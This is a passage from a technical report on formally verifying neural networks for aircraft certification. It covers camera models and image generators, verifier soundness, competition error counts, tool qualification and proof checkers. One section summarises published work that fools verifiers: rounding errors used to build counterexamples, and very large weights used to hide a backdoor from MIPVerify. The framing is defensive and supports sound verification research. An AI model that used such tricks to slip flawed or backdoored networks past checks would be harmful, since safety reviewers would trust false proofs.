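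Katz and colleagues say that a network may sometimes perform better than the discrete table because it is continuous. But an applicant who relies on this advantage can't also use the table as the specification, since any improvement on the table is a departure from it. The network would then need its own requirements, and the ten properties are far from a complete set.

The objection is weaker when the reference is slow to compute, as with the algorithm that Collins's cruise altitude network replaces. Engineers can check the network against the old algorithm on the ground, but they still need an argument for the inputs they didn't check. A proof could contribute to that argument in a way that the old algorithm alone doesn't.

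## Proofs for networks that take camera images

The ACAS Xu networks take five measured quantities, so an engineer can write "the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away" as a limit on one input. A network that detects runways in camera images receives only pixel values, but its requirements concern the scene in front of the camera. To prove anything useful about such a network, engineers first need another way to describe the images it should handle.

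### Requirements about scenes, inputs made of pixels

Suppose the requirement is to detect the runway within 3 nautical miles in light fog. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels gives the network 196,608 inputs, each between 0 and 1. To state the requirement as an input-output property, engineers need the set $X$ of all images that show a runway within that distance in that weather. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem with a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They would have had to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

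Nobody has a formula for deciding whether an image belongs to $X$. A program that could decide this would itself be a runway detector, and engineers who could write and verify one wouldn't need the network. If they trained a second network to decide, the specification would be as hard to trust as the first network.

Limits on each pixel don't help either. A runway can appear almost anywhere in the image, so nearly every pixel would need the full range from 0 to 1. The resulting box would also contain images of car parks and random noise, for which "runway detected" is the wrong answer. Verification tools also usually need $X$ to be convex, meaning that the midpoint between any two members is also a member. A range of permitted speeds is convex, but the set of runway images is not, because averaging an image with the runway on the left and one with it on the right gives an image with two faint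 runways.

The runway-sign reader described earlier has requirements of this kind. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel could refine "less than 75 metres from the aircraft" into a sign height of 10 to 30 pixels, but they left "normal lighting conditions" in words, even in the requirements for the network itself. They treated the training images as the network's requirements and reviewed them for accuracy and consistency. Testers can work from those images, but a few hundred images are only isolated points in the input space.

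Researchers therefore replace $X$ with something they can describe. The last column below is a judgement based on the wording of EASA's objectives, not a decision by EASA.

| Substitute for the set of images | Added assumption | What a proof could support |
|---|---|---|
| All small pixel changes to a recorded image | The recorded images represent the ODD | Stability (LM-12) near those images |
| A range of brightness, blur or fog applied to a recorded image | The formula matches the real effect | Robustness (LM-13) near those images |
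| All images from a geometric camera model | The real camera and scene match the model | Requirements on behaviour (LM-10), for simple scenes |
| All images from a learned generator | The generator can produce every image that matters | LM-10, if the applicant can justify the generator |
| Estimated probabilities of perception errors | The test images represent service conditions | The system safety argument, without DO-333 credit |

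### Changes to recorded images

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, studied a network that draws a box around the runway. They measured its accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $b$ shares with the true box $b^*$, divided by the total area the two boxes cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b, b^*) = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap b^*)}{\text{area}(b \cup b^*)}.$$

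The property is that the IoU stays at or above 0.5 for every permitted change to an image. A bound-propagation tool first computes a range for each of the box's four coordinates. Cohen and colleagues then find the lowest IoU of any box within those ranges. The IoU falls as a coordinate moves away from its true value, so the worst box has every coordinate at one end of its range, and they need to check only 16 combinations. At the smallest noise level in the table below, this exact calculation proved the property for 97.2% of the images, while ordinary interval arithmetic proved it for 25%.

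The network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 17 million parameters. The experiment used 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. Each cell gives the size of the change and the share of images for which the tool proved the property.

| Change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
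| Independent noise on every pixel | 0.0004: 97.2% | 0.0006: 75.0% | 0.0008: 27.8% |
| Same brightness added to every pixel | 0.004: 94.4% | 0.006: 86.1% | 0.008: 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01: 82.5% | 0.02: 58.8% | 0.03: 38.1% |

These changes are tiny if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. A camera that records 256 levels of brightness has steps of about 0.004, so the largest noise in the table is a fifth of a step. The brightness changes can be ten times larger because a single number describes each one, while noise lets 196,608 numbers vary independently. The largest brightness change is still only about two steps, and a passing cloud can easily cause a bigger one.

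Pixel balls (sets of images in which every pixel stays within $\varepsilon$ of a recorded image) would fit the requirement badly even if better tools allowed proofs for larger ones. If the edge of a white marking on black tarmac moves by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1. A ball that includes this movement has a radius of 1 and therefore contains every possible image.

The runway detector is also only the first stage of a system that estimates the aircraft's position. A second network finds the corners of the runway inside the box. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with earlier proofs about such a network. Those proofs covered all the test images only for noise up to $10^{-8}$, so the two stages together have that much smaller limit.

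An IoU of 0.5 may not be the right requirement. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that the predicted box should enclose the whole runway, because position estimates become unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. A box that covers only the left half of the true box has an IoU of 0.5, so it would pass even though it can miss two of the four corners. Cohen and colleagues leave open which threshold to require and at what distance the detector should be stable. Their network was less stable further from the runway, and 3 nautical miles is almost three times as far as their most distant image.

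### Fog as a formula

Changes in brightness and contrast are semantic perturbations, which are image changes that correspond to real conditions in the scene, such as light or weather. Engineers can describe some semantic perturbations using a formula with only a few parameters.

For the fog requirement, they would first have to replace "light fog" with a number. Meteorologists reserve the word "fog" for visibility below 1 km, so the requirement might instead specify a visibility $V$ of at least 6 km. Let $x_i^0$ be the value of pixel $i$ in clear air, $d_i$ the distance to whatever that pixel shows, and $a$ the brightness of the haze. A simple model is

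$$x_i = t_i\,x_i^0 + (1 - t_i)\,a, \qquad t_i = 0.05^{\,d_i/V}.$$

A runway 3 nautical miles away keeps about 6% of its contrast when visibility is 6 km and about 19% when it is 10 km. A proof for all visibilities $V$ from 6 to 10 km would be much closer to the requirement than a proof about pixel noise, and would support LM-13 near each recorded image.

The engineers would then have to justify the formula, which assumes uniform haze with no glare from lights and needs the distance to everything in the picture. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, which uses vision-based landing as its example, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) agree that pixel noise can represent sensor errors but not semantic ones. They add that the methods for semantic changes either modify the training or need a full model of how the image forms, which may be impractical.

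### A camera model from geometry

A full model is practical if the scene is simple enough. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) reduces a runway to two white lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, on a black background. In a pinhole camera, a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears at a horizontal position proportional to $X/Z$, so the runway looks half as wide from twice as far away. A pixel is white if one of the lines crosses it.

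ReLU networks can't compute that division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid it by describing the aircraft's position through the points where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. From those points, ReLUs with hand-calculated weights can compute which pixels the line crosses. This takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 17,408 per line for a 16-by-16-pixel image. Connecting this camera network to the landing controller, which has two layers of 128 ReLUs, gives a single network that maps position to control command. The set $X$ is then a box in a few variables again, and an ordinary verification tool can handle it.

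They divided the possible positions into 4,096 cubes and checked that the aircraft avoids one specified unsafe region over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. They report times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, averaging 76 seconds per cube, and conclude that the controller is safe. At that rate, all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days. They acknowledge that the model has no image noise and that the method scales poorly with the number of pixels.

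Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, apply the same idea to any flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. They train a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation, with a guaranteed bound on the error. The bound holds under four main conditions:

- Engineers have calibrated the camera.
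- The whole object is visible.
- Positions that produce the same image are close together.
- The real black-and-white image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount.

In a trial with real images of a traffic sign, the errors stayed within the bound. An applicant could check the first three conditions by measurement and geometry. The fourth is harder to check, because worn paint, tyre marks and snow change how a runway marking looks.

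*Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles more realistic scenes, in which up to 750,000 small blurred blobs reproduce a real place. It computes bounds on every image the camera could take from a continuous range of positions. However, each runway would need its own reconstruction, and one made in summer wouldn't include snow.

### A learned generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a network that had learned to imitate it. They trained a generator $g$ together with a second network that tried to tell its pictures from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline, its heading error $\theta$, and two numbers $z$ that stand for everything else, such as where the aircraft is between two centreline dashes. If $c$ is the controller, the steering command is

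$$u = c(g(p, \theta, z)),$$

which has four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They divided the values of $p$ and $\theta$ into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each cell for every permitted $z$. From these bounds, they proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees is near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. For some states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis couldn't rule out leaving the runway.

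This guarantee covers only the images that $g$ can produce. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list two simplifications behind it: Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and they replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitated it. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway.

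Katz and colleagues also narrowed the input set after seeing their first results. The generator often produced flawed images when $z$ was near the edge of its range, so they cut the range of each of its two numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations. This was sensible, but an applicant who did the same would have to show that the discarded combinations don't correspond to anything a real camera could see, which is hard when $z$ has no physical meaning.

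Later generators deal with this in different ways. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes $z$, so the generator draws exactly one image for each state. That makes the analysis easier, but the proof no longer covers any variation in light or weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead makes each number in $z$ a physical quantity, such as a measure of the lighting, so a reviewer can compare its permitted range with the ODD.

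Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on a simulated car that must brake for an obstacle, with 10,000 cells of distance and speed.

| Images | Generator | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 32 × 32 | Older type, 430,000 parameters | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, 32 × 32 | New type, 29,000 parameters | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Cai, Fan and Bak had left 3,868 of the grey cells unresolved. Most of the unresolved colour cells are ones that Akinwande and colleagues hadn't analysed yet. The network doesn't cause most of the collisions. Under the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car by about 7.9 metres per second squared, which is too little to stop in time from nearly a third of the starting states.

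The colour results required replacing the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. The replacement's average error in estimating distance was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the original type of network. An applicant who made the same choice would get a proof about a less accurate system.

The grey benchmark shows that a tool can now reach a verdict on every cell of a small camera-based problem. However, Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that the generator matches the camera, and the benchmark result doesn't provide one.

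### Error rates in place of the camera and the network

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) counted how often TaxiNet was wrong on 11,108 test images instead of modelling its camera or its weights. It correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, so they assigned a probability of 0.675 to a correct classification in that case. A model checker then combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate how likely the aircraft was to go more than 8 metres from the centreline.

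The method works for a network of any size, but it assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in service. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters by separating bright images from dark ones. TaxiNet's heading estimates were right for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. Over 40 time steps, the worst-case probability of an error was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 0.307, which greatly overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark.

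Rare mistakes are another difficulty. In the 2,101 test images of one heading, left or right, TaxiNet never mistook it for the other, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. With 95% confidence, the data show only that the rate is below about 0.14%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) instead gives each probability a confidence interval. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for their results, but only for four time steps, and they left out mistakes that never occurred in the data. They suggest that a formal proof could rule out certain mistakes.

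The model checker's calculation is rigorous, but its result is an estimated probability of failure, which doesn't establish that the software complies with a requirement. The result therefore wouldn't earn DO-333 credit, though it could inform the system safety assessment. Durand and colleagues report that EASA considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient for a learned component.

### Whether an applicant can justify the camera model

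Under DO-333, an applicant who relies on a camera model has to justify it as an assumption and show that it is conservative. A conservative camera model can produce every image the real camera could take in the ODD. It may also produce unrealistic images, which only make the proof harder, but if it misses an image the real camera could take, the proof doesn't cover that situation.

No camera model will match every pixel exactly. Engineers can allow for this by proving that

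$$c(g(s, z) + e)\ \text{is acceptable for all permitted } s, z \text{ and all } \lVert e \rVert_\infty \le r,$$

where $s$ is the aircraft's state and $e$ is the difference between the real image and the generated one. The assumption is then that every real image lies within $r$ of one that the generator can produce for the same state. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their generator with pixel noise in future work, and the fourth condition of Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry is similar.

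Engineers can test this assumption on images from flights, but only by sampling. If 10,000 independent images all lie within $r$, the engineers can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of images from the same conditions lie outside it. At ten images per second, that still allows one image outside $r$ every five or six minutes.

The value of $r$ is also a problem. On images it hadn't seen in training, the best taxiing generator of Akinwande and colleagues had a typical error of 0.032 per pixel. The largest noise level in the runway detection table is one fortieth of that, and the tool proved only 27.8% of cases at that level. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ, but it suggests that current proofs can't cover the mismatch between a generator and a camera.

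An applicant has the best chance of earning credit with a geometric model of standard markings, because optics and measurement can justify most of the model. A learned image generator has only statistical support. A proof that uses one still covers every position and heading, but the evidence that the proof applies to the real aircraft is no stronger than the sample of images supporting the generator.

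### Proofs alongside data, tests and monitors

A proof with a doubtful camera model can still strengthen an argument that also rests on other evidence. Durand and colleagues propose an argument for landing that combines controlled datasets, a statistical estimate of the failure rate over the whole ODD, and conventional software that monitors the network's output and keeps it within bounds. They leave out formal verification because they consider it too slow for real aerospace networks. In their example, the system must not fail to detect the runway more than once in 10,000 approaches. To show this by flight tests alone with 95% confidence, an applicant would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

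A monitor can also reduce the number of wrong estimates that reach the controller. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived rules from TaxiNet's internal values that flag images the network is likely to get wrong. The rules accepted 82.1% of the test images, and among those the share of correct heading estimates rose from 70% to 76%. If the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after several rejections in a row. The model checker calculated a lower probability of leaving the taxiway with the monitor than without it.

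They note that a local robustness check could serve the same purpose if it were fast enough. The aircraft would then check the image it had just taken, and nobody would have to show that a set of recorded images represents the ODD. The check still wouldn't show whether the estimate was right. With a geometric model, the aircraft could also draw the runway as it should look from the estimated position and reject the estimate if the camera image differs by more than $r$. The aircraft would then test each image instead of relying on an assumption about all future images.

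Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) build a broader argument of this kind in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA that doesn't represent FAA policy. Their hypothetical level A system uses three cameras to align an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown. They consider it insufficient to analyse the network alone, and use the Overarching Properties to connect its robustness, accuracy and data to the hazards of the whole system. A proof could be one premise in such an argument.

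For the fog requirement, an applicant could record approaches in measured visibility and prove that the detector is stable around those recordings for all visibilities between 6 and 10 km. A monitor could then compare the detector's output with satellite navigation. The proof might replace some tests at intermediate visibilities, but the applicant would still need flights to show that the formula describes real fog.

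## Soundness and qualification of verification tools

A program produced every network proof in the preceding examples, and programs have bugs. Premise 4 of the argument for DO-333 credit, that the analysis is sound, combines three claims for a neural network. First, the algorithm must be sound on paper, so that an ideal computer running it would never report a false property as proved. Second, the program must implement that algorithm correctly. Third, the bounds the program reports must hold even though computers round most arithmetic results.

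SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, fails on the first claim. It samples the network's outputs, searches for violations near the most extreme ones, and can report a proof if it finds none. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". The leading tools use algorithms supported by published mathematical arguments, so most of the doubt about those tools concerns the program and its arithmetic.

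### Rounding inside the verifier

As in the earlier sum with 100,000,000, rounding can erase a small number when a computer adds it to a much larger one. In double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, $(1 + 10^{16}) - 10^{16}$ gives 0 instead of 1, because the numbers the format can represent just above $10^{16}$ are 2 apart.

Putting these constants into a network is enough to produce a false proof. For $x$ between 0 and 1, let

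$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10^{16}), \qquad y = h - 10^{16}.$$

The ReLU is always active, so $y = x$ and the output reaches 1. A verifier that propagates intervals in ordinary double precision gets an upper bound of $10^{16}$ for $h$ and 0 for $y$, and reports a proof that $y$ never exceeds 0.5. Software that runs the network in the same order and format also outputs 0, so the property happens to hold for that software. Software that first combines the two constants outputs 1 when $x = 1$, which violates the property.

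Directed rounding prevents the false proof. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the upper bound for $h$ becomes $10^{16} + 2$ and the range for $y$ becomes 0 to 2, which is loose but correct. Urban and Miné conclude from industrial practice that tools for safety-critical software should be sound for floating-point computations too. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is one of the few network verifiers whose developers claim this soundness. They claim it only for CPUs, although PyRAT can also run on GPUs.

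Real networks don't contain constants like $10^{16}$, but small errors accumulate over many operations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these errors to construct counterexamples. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer program to Gurobi, a commercial solver. They took an image that MIPVerify had reported as robust and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used MIPVerify to find the image in the verified neighbourhood where the correct class led by the smallest margin. Finally, they made random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel, keeping the image inside that neighbourhood, until the running network changed its answer.

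Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The method worked for 32 images with a fast GPU algorithm that has larger rounding errors, but for only 8 with matrix multiplication on the same GPU. A proof can therefore hold for one implementation of a network and fail for another with identical weights.

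CROWN, the bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on, was harder to exploit because its bounds are looser. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but for none of the darkened ones. To get a false result from it, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. Verifiers often merge a ReLU that is always on with the next layer, calculating combined weights that the running network never uses. Jia and Rinard built a network whose last ReLU was exactly at the point of switching on. CROWN reported that this ReLU always stayed off, but they found inputs that switched it on in all five implementations.

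Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also attacked MIPVerify through the network's weights in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They used very large weights to make small terms disappear in rounding, much as in the example above, and hid a backdoor from the verifier.

An applicant has no reason to sabotage its own network, and a comfortable margin makes an accidental failure of this kind unlikely. If the limit is 500 hours, a computed bound of 480 is much less vulnerable to rounding error than one of 499.9999999. But Jia and Rinard warn against just choosing a small safety margin, because scaling up a network's scores also scales up the rounding errors. The margin should come from a calculated bound on the rounding error for that network. They also suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, which can eliminate rounding differences. This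 looks like the simplest solution for a small airborne network, though the engineers would have to train and verify the network in that form.

### Wrong results in competitions

The organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know the right answer to a problem in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second tool has to supply a valid counterexample. If it does, the proof counts as wrong. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

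The table gives the number of wrong results for the seven tools that took part in both 2025 and 2026. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted them twice, once accepting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, and once allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
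| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

These counts mix false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, and an applicant would need to know how many of a tool's errors are false proofs. Agate, an early-stage tool that first entered in 2026, had 955 wrong results, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Even without that breakdown, NeuralSAT's 94 wrong results, more than 3% of its answers, are far too many for a tool whose output nobody checks.

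Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerance because the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. But accepting near misses as counterexamples meant that more proofs counted as wrong, even though some may have been right about the property as written. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network in a fixed reference program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so a borderline case can still depend on how the network is run.

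The organisers also can't detect a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from 2023. Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

### Hidden counterexamples

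Zhou and colleagues built a set of problems with known violations, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them is wrong. For each problem, they picked a random point near the edge of a neighbourhood and trained the network to misclassify it, while also training it to classify correctly the other nearby inputs that a standard attack tried. They then attacked the trained networks much harder, with 5,000 search steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and kept only the planted counterexamples that both this search and a second attack missed. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks.

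| Tool | False proofs | Networks affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 or 7, depending on how it splits the problem | Average pooling | Bug in a shared library, since fixed |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4, depending on how it splits the problem | Average pooling | The same bug |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh units and vision transformers | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None | |
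| PyRAT | 0 | None | |

An average pooling layer slides a small window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use a library called auto_LiRPA, which calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In the affected networks it moved by a different amount, so the library calculated bounds for the wrong layer without giving a warning. The algorithm was sound, and rounding did not cause the error. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how Marabou interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but nobody has confirmed this.

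The pooling bug also shows why agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence. An applicant who had checked α,β-CROWN's result with NeuralSAT would have got the same false proof from both. Of the top four tools in 2026, all but PyRAT also shared a solver, Gurobi. A second verifier is most useful if its bounding library and solver are different from the first's.

Passing the benchmark is limited evidence too. If a tool gave no false proofs on all 206 problems, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of false proofs on similar problems is below about 1.4%. A tool that often runs out of time also has fewer chances to give a false proof. On ordinary problems for the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25%, while α,β-CROWN proved 35% or 45%, depending on how it split the problems.

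### Criteria and levels for tools

Tool qualification is the established way to deal with such errors. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The standard defines three criteria that, together with the software level, determine the tool qualification level (TQL). DO-330 lists the requirements for each TQL.

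Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, where an error in the tool can introduce an error into that software. A code generator is the usual example, and a program that converts a trained model into an inference model could also fall under it. A verifier can fail to detect an error but can't insert one, so it falls under criterion 2 or 3. Criterion 3 applies if the applicant uses the verifier only for the check it automates, and criterion 2 applies if the applicant also relies on its result to drop or reduce other verification or development work.

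Suppose a verifier proves that Collins's cruise altitude network never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's maximum. If the proof only replaces tests of that requirement, criterion 3 applies. If the engineers also use the proof to justify omitting the conventional line of code that caps the output, criterion 2 applies. A false proof would then matter more, because nothing would stop an excessive altitude from reaching the pilot's display.

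| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding level. For TQL-5, the applicant treats the tool largely as a black box, writing down what it must do in the project and showing that it does so in the environment where the engineers will use it. TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, including detailed tool requirements and tests against them.

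At levels C and D, a verifier needs only TQL-5 under either criterion. Since the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 stops at level C, the first applicants would face the lightest qualification if the authority applies the same table to proofs about a trained model. TQL-5 qualification would not establish premise 4, however. DO-333 separately requires a justification that the method is sound, and black-box tests could easily miss errors like the pooling bug, which appears only with particular layer settings.

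### Qualifying a research verifier

α,β-CROWN shows what the work would involve. It runs on PyTorch and on CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs, and it calls Gurobi for some problems. For TQL-5, an applicant would probably start by narrowing the tool's use to one network architecture, a short list of layer types and one form of property. The applicant would also fix the version of every software component, the number format and the model of GPU.

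The central requirement would be that the tool never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. To test this, the engineers need problems with known violations, preferably on networks like their own. They could plant counterexamples in networks with the project's architecture, using the training method of Zhou and colleagues. They could also use the competition's 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a known violation.

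Good competition results would help less than an applicant might hope, because the version that competed may not be the one the applicant uses. α,β-CROWN's developers keep the competition version separate and ask people to use the main version for everything except reproducing the results. The pooling bug caused ten false proofs when α,β-CROWN split on ReLUs and seven when it split the input box, so evidence for one mode doesn't automatically apply to the other.

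TQL-4 would be much harder, because the applicant would need development evidence for software that other organisations wrote for other purposes. An applicant can't reconstruct the requirements and tests for Gurobi, a commercial product, from outside. Removing Gurobi would still leave PyTorch and the GPU libraries. For a small network at level C or D, TQL-5 looks achievable with a frozen version of a current tool. At levels A and B, if the proof also replaces other work, an applicant would do better to find a way to avoid having to trust the verifier.

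### Checking the proof instead of the tool

A verifier can output a proof detailed enough for a much simpler program, a proof checker, to confirm. Because qualification is for tools whose output nobody verifies, the applicant could then qualify only the checker. In September 2026, EASA described a similar principle for AI-based tools, saying that those whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification.

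The earlier proof that the network computing $y = |x_1 - x_2|$ never exceeds 1.5 shows what a checker does. The verifier splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, as before. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the equations for the two ReLUs and the output add up to

$$y - x_1 + x_2 = 0.$$

An input that violated the property would have $y$ above 1.5, while $x_1$ is at most 1 and $x_2$ is at least 0, so the left side would be above 0.5. This is a contradiction, and the other case works the same way. The certificate records the split and, for each case, the multiplier for each equation (here all 1). Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover everything and recalculates each sum, without searching.

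*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such certificates to Marabou. Marabou reported 113 proofs when run on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. The certificates contained more than 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per proof. The checker rejected Marabou's proofs for 77 of these cases, which left 97 of the 113 proofs confirmed in full. cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, then showed that all 77 cases were impossible, as Marabou had concluded, taking less than 20 seconds for each.

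Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than finding the proofs. However, Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce certificates, so the overhead relative to the full tool may be higher. The certificates also don't cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the problem before the search starts. A bug there could change the problem, and the checker would then confirm a proof about the altered problem.

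The same idea suits tools based on linear bounds. The certificate could be the slopes of the lower lines and the list of splits. An unqualified GPU program could spend hours finding good slopes, and a small checker could then recalculate the bounds with directed rounding. The checker would have to do this for every final case, and some problems may have no short certificate. A single input is enough to disprove a property of a ReLU network, but computer scientists don't know whether every true property has a proof of manageable length.

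### Checkers with their own proofs

A checker can have bugs and rounding errors too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker is much simpler than Marabou, but an applicant would still have to justify both its code and its arithmetic.

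Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote Marabou's proof checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version, Imarabou, uses exact arithmetic. They proved that it applies Farkas's lemma correctly, building on earlier formal proofs of the lemma in the proof assistants Isabelle, Coq (now called Rocq) and ACL2. They also proved that splitting a ReLU into two cases covers all possibilities and that the eight rules Marabou uses to tighten bounds are valid. They left for future work a proof that the checker as a whole accepts only correct proofs.

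Imarabou confirmed all 90 proofs in a test on a robot navigation network. It took about 106 seconds per proof, while the C++ checker took 0.05 seconds. At Imarabou's speed, checking one proof for each of the 100,000 boxes in the earlier five-input example would take about four months on one processor. The engineers could split the work among many computers, and Desmartin and colleagues expect faster data structures to help.

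*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses a larger part of the problem using Lean, a proof assistant in which a small, trusted program checks every proof. TorchLean defines mathematically what each network operation does, and uses that definition both to run networks and to check certificates from CROWN-type tools. It can interpret the same network in exact or rounded arithmetic, which makes it harder to prove something about one version and run the other. Two of the co-authors, Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, also lead the α,β-CROWN team, so the leading verifier and a formal checker may become more closely integrated. The proof does not cover GPU programs, as George and colleagues state explicitly.

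Certificate checking is not yet routine. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates for all proofs as a longer-term goal of the competition, so most published evidence of how well today's tools scale comes from results that nobody has checked this way.

### What remains trusted

A checker confirms that a proof matches the problem it was given, so engineers still have to trust the description of that problem, including the network file. George and colleagues list mismatches that can arise when software exports or reads a network, such as a different rule for padding the edges of an image or a different order of dimensions. If the checker misreads the network in the same way as the verifier, it will accept the proof.

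The parser, which reads the property, is another source of error. VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, originally had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and common parsers for several programming languages. These help, although a bug in a shared parser could affect every tool that uses it.

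The property file can be wrong even if every program reads it correctly. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the property counts as proved if none exists. Suppose engineers want to show that a bearing network never predicts 500 hours or more when a scaled vibration reading is between 0.6 and 0.8. The file should specify a reading in that range and a prediction of at least 500. If someone types 0.9 in place of 0.6, no reading can satisfy both limits, so the proof succeeds trivially, as it did with the contradictory precondition for the fuel warning, and the checker accepts it.

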